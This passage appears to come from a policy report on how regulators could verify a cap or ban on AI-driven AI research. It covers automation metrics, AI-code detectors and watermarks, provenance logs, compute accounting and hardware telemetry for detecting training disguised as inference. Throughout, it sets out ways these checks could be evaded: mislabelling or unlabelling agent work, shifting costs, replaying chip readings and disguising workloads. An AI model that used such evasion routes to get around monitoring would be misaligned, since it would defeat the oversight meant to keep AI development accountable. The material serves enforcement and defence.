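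**Capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100**

Total spending includes labour, compute and other costs. Companies already track these amounts for budgets and taxes, so reporting the total takes little extra work. The figure is moderately sensitive because it reveals the basic structure of research spending, but no specific techniques.

OpenAI's figures allow a worked example for one researcher. The investor Tunguz puts the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents at $14 a day in late March 2026. By mid-August it was more than $600. OpenAI has not published a matching labour cost, so this example assumes $2,000 a day, or $500,000 a year over 250 working days. The $10,000 and $12,000 for other compute (each researcher's share of experiments and training runs) are also illustrative.

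| Case | Labour per day | Agents per day | Other compute per day | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March, agents only | $2,000 | $14 | – | 0.7% |
| Mid-August, agents only | $2,000 | $600 | – | 23.1% |
| Late March, all compute | $2,000 | $14 | $10,000 | 83.4% |
| Mid-August, all compute | $2,000 | $600 | $10,000 | 84.1% |
| Late March agent use, larger training budget | $2,000 | $14 | $12,000 | 85.7% |

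If agent spending is the only compute cost counted, its forty-fold rise lifts the share from under 1% to 23% (600 ÷ (2,000 + 600)). But the official formula includes all research compute, so the same rise moves the result by less than one percentage point. A 20% larger training budget moves it by more than two points even if automation doesn't change. Chan and colleagues recognise that large training runs, changing compute prices and waste can all affect the measure, and suggest combining it with the distribution of compute. That combination looks essential for enforcement. The figure worth requesting is the cost of internal agents alone, alongside the cost of labour.

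Even that number depends on how the company prices its agents. OpenAI valued its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges customers. If running the models cost the company a third as much, the August figure of $600 would become $200 and the agents-only share would fall to 9%. A company under a cap could lower its reported share by switching to the lower price, charging some agent use to a product team, or counting bonuses as research labour. Falling prices would also hide growth in agent use, because a company that used twice as many tokens at half the price would report the same spending.

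The median also hides the heaviest users. Fortune noted that researchers at the 90th percentile spend more than ten times as much as the typical researcher. In a hypothetical team of ten where nine people spend $600 a day on agents and one spends $7,000, the median gives a share of 23%, while total spending gives 38%. A small group doing prohibited research could be among the heavy users, so an inspector would want the full distribution. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and a company could lower its average by widening that definition further.

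### Automation without faster progress

A company might respond to these figures by pointing to its results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, concluded that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end, but that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt reports that DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

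The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much looser than autonomous self-improvement. Both accounts can be true, because AI help may be keeping progress steady as research gets harder. An index of results cannot separate the effect of AI help from that of harder research. A steady index would be relevant if a California regulator had to show that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but it would not be a defence against a ban on AI-driven development itself.

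OpenAI's count of experiments has a similar weakness. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's compute had also grown considerably since 2025.

Steady progress in automating research may also be a poor guide to what happens next. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do most research tasks while one activity that still needs people, such as setting the overall direction, limits the pace of the whole process. Suppose a project once took 100 hours, and AI systems now do 95 hours of that work in one hour. People still need five hours to choose the direction and judge the results, so the project takes six. If AI then speeds up those five hours by the same factor, the whole project takes just over one hour. A regulator tracking the share of tasks that AI does would see it rise only from 95% to 100%, while research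 became almost six times as fast.

Most of the metrics also measure only automation that has already happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but they predict real use imprecisely. Permission lists may be more helpful, since a company that follows its own rules must permit agents to launch training runs on their own before they start doing so. An inspector who received every change to the list, instead of a yearly copy, could ask the company why it made the change.

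### The motive to understate

Companies now have commercial reasons to advertise how much AI does for them, but a ban or cap would reverse that incentive. Chan and colleagues think companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify companies' own figures. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data, for example by running the staff surveys with a standard method.

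Figures published before a ban could serve as a baseline. If Anthropic reported next year that Claude wrote 30% of its code, an inspector could ask why the share had fallen by 50 points. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a new definition of authorship or a different set of codebases. A regulator would do better to set the definitions early, while companies still have little to gain from choosing convenient ones. These include who counts as a researcher, which code to count and how to price internal agents.

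Falsifying several metrics consistently is also harder than falsifying one. If a company moved its agent costs to another budget, its researchers would still spend their days reviewing agents' work, and its permission settings would still let those agents start experiments. If it reported a sharp drop in agent use but no change in the number of staff or experiments, it would have to explain who was now doing the agents' work.

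## Tracing code, experiments and papers to AI systems

An inspector who doubts a company's figures can try to establish from the work itself whether a person or an AI system produced it. The inspector can run detectors that search finished code or text for signs of machine authorship, or check provenance records, which the company makes during the work to show which person or AI system produced each part. Detectors can help when those records are missing, but they are much less reliable.

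### How detectors work

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of code, and it tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Some detectors therefore use a language model to measure how predictable a piece of code is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to most of the tokens. DetectGPT, a method first developed for prose, makes small changes to a text and measures how much less probable the text becomes. The drop tends to be larger for machine-written text, because a model's choices are already close to the most probable ones. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) describes a version for code, AIGCode Detector, which combines the code's perplexity with how much that perplexity varies across altered copies.

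Other detectors measure style. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested some that count loops and "if" statements and measure how deeply they are nested and the density of empty lines. Others compare how often particular words and variable names occur.

A trained detector is a neural network that learns the differences between human-written and AI-written code from labelled examples. According to *Droid* (2025), developers commonly collect functions that people wrote, have ChatGPT write counterparts, and train the network on both.

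All these methods depend on knowing what a model's output looks like. Outsiders have no samples from an unreleased model, so an inspector would have to make the company supply some. With access to the model itself, the inspector could also calculate perplexity directly instead of relying on a substitute.

### Estimating AI's share of code on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) used a trained detector to measure how quickly programmers adopted AI. They collected 31 million commits (saved sets of changes) that 160,097 developers made to open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2019 to 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States and 60,000 were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The team then extracted 5 million functions, which are self-contained blocks of code.

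The team trained the detector on human and AI functions that did the same job. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. One language model described each human function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description. On examples held back from training, the detector's AUC was 0.96, meaning it would score a randomly chosen AI function above a randomly chosen human one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

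By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India. The share was 37% among newcomers to GitHub and 27% among the most experienced developers. These figures predate the spread of coding agents, so they are now mainly a historical baseline.

The estimates are not simply the share of functions that the detector flagged, since some flags are wrong. The preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), gives the correction:

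**Estimated AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI-written code that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written code that it flags by mistake. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%, and the detector flags 34% of a company's functions. The estimated AI share is then (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. An inspector could use this method to check the AI share a company publishes without knowing which functions AI wrote.

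However, the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of human code at this company instead of 10%, the same 34% implies an AI share of only 20%. Daniotti et al. found that their detector was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with users, although retraining helped.

### Unfamiliar, edited and mixed code

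Detectors usually do well on code like their training examples and much worse on anything else. A detector that Chauhan and Nur entered in a research competition had a macro-F1 of 0.993 on validation data but 0.845 on the final test (*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of AI code that the detector flags) in one number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories. The competition's training data consisted of short algorithmic snippets, about 457,000 of the 500,000 in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), which describes another entry. The test added five programming languages, as well as research and production code.

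An inspector would need to examine research code. Orel and colleagues built a benchmark of 2 million samples, with AI-written code from 77 models, and tested detectors on kinds of code that were absent from the detectors' training data, including research code. The average macro-F1 was 0.63 when the programming language and the kind of code were both in the training data, and 0.20 when only the kind of code was new. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. The averages include some poor detectors, but even the best detector the team trained scored below random guessing overall.

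There were also human samples that every detector misclassified as AI-written, but no AI sample that they all missed. Agreement between several detectors would therefore be weak grounds for accusing a company.

People and AI agents edit each other's code at frontier developers, so much of it has mixed authorship. In a test by Orel and colleagues, the best detector identified only 39% of hybrid code correctly and labelled 58% of it as entirely AI-written. Patterson and colleagues had models rewrite selected blocks in 4,196 Python files, then tested whether two detectors could find the AI-written lines. One detector achieved the highest F1 score for individual lines, 0.56. The other flagged nearly every line, so it caught 99% of one model's substantive lines, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI-written.

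*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test under conditions closer to an inspector's. The researchers gathered 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, used labels to identify commits by five coding agents, and then removed the labels to see whether detectors could still find those commits. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the main test. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859 and caught about half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents.

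Most of the signal came from the commit messages. The typical Claude Code message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's. When the team compared commits whose messages and changes were similar in size, the AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.54 with one detector and 0.60 with another, which is not much better than guessing. A company could therefore make its agents' work harder to detect, even unintentionally, by adopting a house style with shorter commit messages.

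Detection was worse still for an agent missing from the training data. One detector trained without Claude Code caught only 0.5% of its commits at the threshold chosen for the other agents. Performance also changed over time. For a detector trained only on June 2025 data, the AUC for GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months and then recovered to 0.78. The dip coincided with a period when fewer of Copilot's messages followed its usual template.

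Identifying which model did the work is a separate problem, and it matters for Becker's proposed waiting period, which would apply to new models rather than to AI in general. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% for identifying which of five agents had submitted a change, but its method started from work known to come from one of those five. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on matching code to one of 11 model families or to a human author, and the best macro-F1 was only 0.33. A new internal model would be even harder to identify unless the inspector had samples of its work.

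### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common AI-written code is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 10% of human code, and an inspector runs it on 10,000 changes.

| | 1% of changes are AI-written | 80% of changes are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | 100 | 8,000 |
| AI-written changes flagged | 90 | 7,200 |
| Human-written changes | 9,900 | 2,000 |
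| Human-written changes flagged | 990 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 97.3% |

At 1%, the detector produces eleven false alarms for every correct flag. Horikawa and colleagues' results show the same effect in practice. Their figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged only about 6% of human commits, but two thirds of its flags were wrong because people made far more commits than agents did.

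When AI writes 80% of code changes, roughly Anthropic's published share, nearly every flag is correct, but a flag does little to identify prohibited work. Suppose 100 of the 8,000 AI-written changes belong to a prohibited project. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 7,310 other changes. Prohibited work then makes up 1.2% of the flagged changes, compared with 1% of all changes, so the inspector would do almost as well by picking changes at random. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because permitted and prohibited work would both be AI-written.

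Detectors are still useful where a rule requires people to do a particular job themselves. If a company says that no AI system worked on the code for its shutdown controls, but detectors flag several parts of that code, an inspector would have a reason to ask for the logs.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's output. *MATRIX* (2026) distinguishes between watermarks added while a model writes and those added to finished code. To watermark finished code, a program chooses between ways of writing the same thing. For example, "x += 1" could stand for 0 and "x = x + 1" for 1, and a series of these choices encodes a message.

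A developer can watermark code as it is generated by changing how the model picks tokens. In a simple version, a secret key determines which half of the possible tokens are favoured at each step, and the model is adjusted to pick those more often. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In unwatermarked code, about 100 of every 200 freely chosen tokens would be favoured, give or take 7, so a count of 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark.

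But code offers few free choices. After a programmer opens a bracket or names a variable, the language's rules and the program's purpose dictate much of what follows. *RoCoMark* (2026) notes that changing even one token can stop a program from compiling or alter what it does. A short function might have only 20 free choices. If the model picks a favoured token in 14 of them, the proportion is the same as 140 in 200, but about 6% of ordinary functions of that length would reach 14 by chance.

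*CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) describes two watermarking methods, SWEET and EWD. SWEET adds a watermark only where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from, and EWD gives tokens at those points more weight when checking for the watermark. Skipping the other tokens helps SWEET keep the code working, but it leaves fewer places to put the watermark.

Later edits can also damage a watermark. *SynMark* (2026) reports that existing methods work poorly when code is changed without altering what it does, for instance by renaming variables. Strengthening the watermark doesn't solve this problem and may cause the model to write faulty code. *SynMark* and *RoCoMark* both propose more durable designs, but programmers and agents rename, reformat and rewrite code every day, so these watermarks will have to withstand frequent edits.

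A frontier developer runs its own internal models, so it can switch off their watermarks. A regulator could require watermarks and hold a copy of the key, but output without a watermark could still have been written by a person, heavily edited, or produced by a model that never had watermarking. A company willing to watermark its internal models' output faithfully could also log that output, and the logs would be more informative.

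### Papers and experiment write-ups

Methods such as DetectGPT also work on memos, experiment write-ups and papers. Prose probably gives them more evidence than code does, because a writer can phrase the same finding in many ways. *AgenTag* (2026), which tried to tell coding agents apart, found that descriptions of the code changes alone worked nearly as well (0.89) as the descriptions, the code and everything else combined (0.91).

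Research and its write-up can have different authors. An AI-text detector would flag a report drafted by a model even if a scientist designed and ran the experiment. It would find nothing if an agent chose and ran the experiment and a person wrote the summary by hand. AI editing of a human draft makes the detector's results even harder to interpret.

It is more useful to trace a paper's results back to the experiments that produced them. Research teams commonly use experiment trackers, databases that store each run's settings, code version and scores. An inspector can pick a number from a paper, find the run it came from, and check which account started that run and which agent session wrote its code. If the company can't match an important result to any run, it should explain why, regardless of who wrote the paper.

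### Records made during the work

Version-control software can already show which account saved each line of code, through a command called "git blame". But *Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that this command does not show whether a person, an AI system or both made the change. Several newer kinds of record are meant to provide that information.

| Record | What it links together | What it leaves open |
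|---|---|---|
| Commit label | A saved change and a named agent | Which parts the agent wrote, and whether unlabelled changes are human |
| Agent Trace record | Lines in a file, a type of author, a model and a conversation | Who approved the work, and whether anyone altered the record |
| Agent session log | A request and the agent's messages, commands and results | What people decided outside the session |
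| Experiment tracker | A run, its settings, its code version and its results | Whether a person or an agent used the account that started it |
| Signed ledger | An entry, the key that signed it and all earlier entries | Whether the entry is true, and whether any work is missing |

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, is the most detailed public proposal for tracing code to AI systems. It defines a common format that any vendor can use. A record might list a particular Claude model as the author of lines 42 to 67 of a file, along with the file's version and a link to the conversation. The format labels each author as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace a line, an inspector would use git blame to find the version that last changed it, then look up the record for that version.

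The format would need stricter rules before a regulator could rely on it. The only required fields are the format version, an ID, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The model, the conversation and even the version of the code are optional. The specification does not cover where to store records or how to preserve them when developers combine or reorder changes. It also has no standard field for a signature or for the person who approved the work, though companies can add their own fields. Thoughtworks reported early interest in April 2026 but rated the format "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not ready for general adoption.

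Agent Trace links to a conversation but does not define what the conversation record should contain. A draft format by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines a record of which code an agent or person produced with a replayable account of the session, including messages, tool use and the agent's reasoning. This would help an inspector find out whether a person asked for a specific change or only gave the agent a broad goal.

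These records are easy to rewrite unless someone protects them. A signed ledger protects them with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from data. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the company sends the latest hash to a regulator each day, it can't quietly replace the whole chain afterwards. The Linux Foundation, which oversees many shared software projects, has adopted a related standard called TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) likens it to a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity.

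A signature proves only that someone with the signing key signed the entry and that the entry has not changed since. If an employee signs an agent's work as their own, the ledger will preserve the false attribution. Work that nobody entered won't appear in the ledger at all. A company could close part of this gap by configuring its research cluster to refuse any job whose code lacks a complete record, though this would block unrecorded experiments only on machines that enforce the rule.

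### What happens when labels are voluntary

Commit labels are currently optional. Horikawa and colleagues note that users of Claude Code can replace its label with any text, and that users and administrators of Cursor can switch its label off. Microsoft changed the default for labelling Copilot's work in three consecutive releases of its code editor. The number of labelled commits may therefore fall just because someone changed a setting.

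Work without an agent label may still involve AI. In one public dataset, 5% of the contributions classed as human contained explicit signs of an agent. Horikawa and colleagues also describe an unlabelled contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The project's maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the public record was not enough to establish who was right.

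Under a ban, staff would probably leave labels off prohibited work more often than off lawful work. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes, 20 of them for a prohibited project. If staff label 95% of the lawful changes and none of the prohibited ones, the company can truthfully report that 93% of its agents' changes are labelled. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record authorship automatically when they save a change, in a signed form that survives later edits. A regulator could also count unlabelled code as AI-written when it calculates the share of a company's code written by AI, so that companies gain nothing by leaving labels out.

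### Who chose, launched and approved an experiment

Even perfect labels would not settle most cases because, like the share of code written by AI, they do not show who directed the work. If an agent writes all the code for an experiment, Agent Trace will label the lines "ai" whether a researcher or the agent devised and launched the experiment.

To tell these cases apart, an inspector needs to know who chose, launched and approved the experiment. The choice should appear in a research plan or an agent's transcript, and the date of the earliest mention matters. Scher lists advance registration of research plans as a possible check on declared organisations. Registration would establish that date before anyone knew the result.

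People and agents need separate accounts so that launch records show which of them started a job. If an agent uses a researcher's login, the job schedule will list the researcher instead of the agent. Approval records should include the approver's name, the time and the exact plan they saw. Launch and approval records should carry the same experiment number as the code and results, so that an inspector can trace a successful change into the next model's training run.

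A transcript can show an agent proposing an idea, but the company can always reply that a researcher had suggested it first in conversation. A regulator could require a named person to write down the reason for each experiment before it starts. If an agent then launched an experiment without such a note, the regulator could presume that the agent had chosen it unless the company produced evidence that a person had.

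## Accounting for the compute used on internal work

Every experiment uses chip time, even if nobody recorded who chose it. If a company knows how many chips it has and what each one did during each hour of a month, it can work out how much compute went to its own agents, training and customers. An inspector can then compare that account with other firms' records and with physical measurements of the chips.

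### Building the account

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including the distribution of compute. Each company would report the FLOP it used for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for its own staff and agents) and serving customers. They think most of the data already exists, because companies probably track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. A pre-training run, for example, takes months of planning and reserved hardware. The main difficulty is sorting jobs into categories.

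The ratio of internal inference to inference for customers is especially informative. If both double, the company may just have grown. If internal inference doubles while inference for customers stays flat, agents are probably doing more of the company's work. But market conditions and investors' demands can also shift this ratio.

The table shows a compute account, with invented shares, for an imaginary company whose 500,000 H100-equivalents provide 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It counts mid-training as part of post-training and adds two rows that an enforcer would need, one for safety work and one for unexplained time.

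| Category | What it covers | Main records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The first phase of training, on very large general datasets | Job scheduler, hardware reservations | 25% |
| Post-training | Later training that shapes a model's skills and behavior | Job scheduler, saved models | 15% |
| Experiments | Smaller runs that test ideas | Job scheduler, experiment tracker | 15% |
| Evaluation | Tests of finished and unfinished models | Job scheduler, test results | 3% |
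| Safety work | Research meant to reduce risks | Project codes, research plans | 2% |
| Internal inference | Agents and chatbots working for the company's staff | Agent logs, internal billing | 10% |
| Serving customers | Requests from users and other businesses | Customer billing, server logs | 25% |
| Idle or unexplained | Repairs, waiting time and missing records | Chip telemetry compared with the scheduler | 5% |

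To build such an account, the company lists every chip it owns or rents and adds up the hours each was available. It then takes job records from its scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. These records show when each job started and ended, how many chips it was assigned and which user account submitted it. Chip telemetry, the readings of power, memory use and activity that chips report, shows whether those chips were busy. Billing records divide the cost among teams and customers.

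Only agent logs can show which requests to a model were for research. The scheduler may list a group of chips that runs a model for the company's researchers as one job lasting several weeks, even though hundreds of people and agents used the model for different projects.

Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs submitted to the cluster and another to label agent and chat logs. An inspector should check both against a random sample labelled by hand. The company should leave unexplained time in its own row instead of spreading it across the others. In this example, the last row amounts to 25,000 chips for the whole month.

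The choice of unit can change the result as much as the labels do. Text generation often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Suppose 30 chips train a model at 40% of their maximum speed, while 70 chips run internal agents at 10%. The agents take up 70% of the chip-hours but perform only 37% of the FLOP (7 ÷ (12 + 7)). A company with a cap on its internal agents' compute would therefore prefer to report FLOP. Chip-hours are better for enforcement, since an inspector can count chips and hours more easily than operations.

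### Jobs that fit more than one category

Safety work is hard to separate from the other categories because it is defined by its purpose, while they are defined by activity. A post-training run might teach a model to follow instructions more faithfully, which makes it both safer and more useful. Developers can also use a test for dangerous hacking skills to see whether those skills have improved. Each job therefore needs two labels, one for the activity and one for the purpose.

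Companies may also have a double incentive to call work "safety". According to Data Governance Signal, California's emergency office could require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation and cap other uses. Reclassifying a chip-hour from capability research to safety work would then help a company meet both rules. A regulator could create a "mixed" label for jobs that serve both purposes, and count them towards the cap but not the minimum.

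Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because much of it looks like inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Companies often run the first step on separate chips that only generate text. If that step took 80% of the post-training time in the example, about 43 million chip-hours of training would look like ordinary use of a model.

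The scheduler should show that the generating chips and the training program belong to the same project. Network traffic can confirm this, because the generating chips repeatedly receive new weights, while a model serving customers usually stays the same for weeks. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

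On shared clusters, the same chips may serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, and a scheduler can record the hours spent on each. Chip-hours are harder to divide when customers and staff send requests to the same copy of a model at the same moment. If the company divides them by tokens, and staff and their agents account for 30% of the tokens on a server that used 10,000 chip-hours, then 3,000 chip-hours count as internal inference. But reading a token usually takes less chip time than writing one, so the company could lower the internal share by choosing a favorable way to count tokens.

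When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider knows how many the developer used and for how long, but the developer knows what they were used for. Each could leave the chips out of its own account, claiming that the other should report them. The simplest rule is that whoever decides what the chips do must report them.

A developer can also pay to use a competitor's model for help with research. This work doesn't use the developer's own chips, so its power meters and schedulers will not register it. The supplier will truthfully report the compute as customer service. Prohibited research could therefore be missing from both companies' research totals unless the buyer is required to count the compute as its own research. The buyer's invoices show how many tokens it bought, and the supplier can convert these to chip-hours. A regulator could also ask each supplier which of its customers are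 frontier developers.

### Applying the account to California's proposed cap

In the monthly report that Becker's bill would require, the imaginary company would list 2% of its compute under risk mitigation, 68% under research and development (pre-training, post-training, experiments, evaluation and internal inference) and 25% under serving customers, with 5% unexplained. The bill would cap the share of compute used for recursive self-improvement, but none of these figures measures that share.

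That number depends on how the law defines the term. If only the agents themselves count, the company's share is at most 10%. If the law also counts experiments that agents design and launch, the share could reach 25%. Adding training runs that use the agents' code and methods could bring it to 65%. With a cap of 20%, the company would comply under the first definition and could break the law under the other two.

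Press accounts of the bill differ on what the compute cap would cover. Focal News describes a cap on the share of compute devoted to AI systems that build more capable successors. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on compute used to build more capable systems, which would also cover research led entirely by people. The second version would be easier to enforce because an inspector would not need to establish what AI agents had contributed.

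A cap on the share of compute also lets the absolute amount grow. A company with 500,000 chips and a 10% cap could use 50,000 for self-improvement. If it bought another 500,000 to serve customers, it could use 100,000. And if its agents needed only a third as much compute to run, they could do three times as much research on the same chips.

Whether a company complies with a cap also depends on the period the cap covers. Suppose a company uses 4% of its compute for self-improvement in each of two months and 22% in the third. If its total compute stays constant, its average for the quarter is 10%, so it meets a quarterly cap of 10% but breaks a monthly one. Monthly reports would reveal the jump, but the state would still have to specify the period.

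According to Focal News, Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still under discussion. Much of that cost would depend on whether companies keep their compute records in a common format, because companies with different research practices may classify the same activities differently, as Chan and colleagues warn.

### Checking the total against outside records

An outsider can start by counting the company's chips. Purchase records, suppliers' delivery lists and serial numbers show what the company owns, and cloud invoices show what it rents. Inspectors can also visit the data centers and count the chips there. The hours on the cloud invoices should match the hours in the company's schedules, and every rented cluster should appear in the company's account of its compute use.

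Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from MIRI, use the term "compute accounting" for a similar process. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips do, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The data center then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation:

**Unverified chip-hours = available chip-hours − chip-hours that inspectors have verified**

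Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on the company's software. Suppose each H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of servers and cooling. The imaginary company's 500,000 H100-equivalents would then draw 700 megawatts. If the company declared only 400,000, those could account for at most 560 megawatts, so a higher reading on the utility's meter would show that the declaration was false.

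Power readings are less useful for finding small omissions. A chip's power draw depends on its workload, so an inspector has to estimate the average load. If the inspector estimates 75% of the maximum when the actual load was 70%, the error is 35 megawatts, equal to the draw of 25,000 chips at full load. A company could hide thousands of chips within an error that size.

Readings from the chips may not be accurate enough either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% only for power readings on Fermi and Kepler chips, two old generations. Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the newer A100 chip. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of chips, but if every chip read 5% too low, the total would also be 5% too low.

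### Telling training from other work

Physical measurements can also test whether individual jobs are labeled correctly. In training, a model makes a prediction, then software calculates how each weight should change and updates the weights. Inference needs only the prediction. Calculating the weight changes takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction, so training uses energy in a different pattern from inference.

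Tang and colleagues showed in 2022 that such signals can distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody is trying to disguise the work. But a company with something to hide may disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, therefore built a classifier and tried to defeat it over five rounds, retraining it each time on the disguises that had worked.

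The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop version to the B200 used in data centers. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them in disguise), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing or sitting idle. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the chips, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the rest of the computer. The counters don't reveal the code, the data or the model's weights, and reading them doesn't slow the job. The researchers then used a random forest, which takes the majority result from a set of decision trees, to classify each run as training or not.

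The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Five seconds of readings worked nearly as well as thirty. When each type of disguise was left out of the classifier's training and then used to test it, average accuracy fell to 92.2%. Accuracy was below 90% on five of the 20 types, and only 43% on the hardest. A company that keeps inventing disguises will therefore sometimes succeed, though the classifier caught training at least 99.6% of the time in every test that spread it across several chips.

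Even a 3% false alarm rate would produce many false flags at the scale of a frontier developer. Suppose a company declares that 100,000 chips are serving customers, but 1,000 of them are secretly training a model. At the rates above, the classifier would flag 989 of the 1,000 and 3,029 of the other 99,000, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. This would reduce the number of chips an inspector has to investigate from 100,000 to about 4,000, though a flag wouldn't prove that any particular job was training. Repeating the test may not reduce the number much further if the classifier keeps flagging the same unusual but lawful jobs.

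The classifier also depends on genuine readings. A cloud provider can collect these from the chips it rents out, because the customer doesn't control the underlying system. This could help expose a developer that splits a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. But a developer that runs its own data center controls the software that reports the counters. It could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a prohibited one. Rahman and Tajdari say that in this case their method would need protection built into the hardware.

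Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested an alternative that does not rely on the developer's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of the current, measured 10 million times a second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip spends that step mainly moving data through memory and its power use becomes steadier.

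Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%, a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of three types and between 48% and 88% of the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%, but they had designed that rule for that specific disguise, so a new disguise might evade detection more often.

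These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and all ran on one chip. Inspectors would need physical access to fit the probes and would probably have to monitor them on site continuously. Fitting probes to a random sample of chips, and moving them without notice, would be more practical than fitting 500,000 probes.

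Both methods also provide less information than an inspector would need to enforce a ban on AI-driven AI development. An agent writing training code and a chatbot answering a customer both use inference, so their power draw may look the same. A training run looks the same whether a person or an agent designed it. Physical measurements can expose training that a company has labelled as customer service, but the inspector still needs agent logs and server records to find out who the inference was for.

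An inspector enforcing the proposed waiting period would need to know which model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that identifies types of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy from more detailed counters. Its measurements make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, so an inspector could use it only for brief checks. Scher lists the more direct option of restricting chips to running only approved models. This would prevent early use of a new model on those chips instead of detecting it afterwards.

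### Re-running a sample of jobs

Inspectors can also repeat part of a job to check that it was what the company declared. For a training run, the company hands over the code, the data and two saved versions of the model, from the start and end of a chosen stretch. The inspector runs the code from the first version and checks that the result matches the second. Small differences are normal because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the two sides must agree on a tolerance beforehand. For inference, the inspector can send a sample of recorded requests to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

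Random sampling reduces the amount of work the inspector has to re-run. Suppose 2% of the chip-hours in a company's account have false descriptions, and re-running always exposes a false one. If the inspector picks chip-hours at random and re-runs the stretch of work containing each one, about 150 picks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false description (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The inspector must choose the sample after the company has submitted its account, or the company could describe the chosen jobs honestly and lie about the rest.

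Re-running a job can also show how many chip-hours it should take. If a company declares 1,000 chip-hours for a job that the inspector repeats in 700, the other 300 may have gone to something else. Re-running can't show why the company ran the job or whether an agent suggested it.

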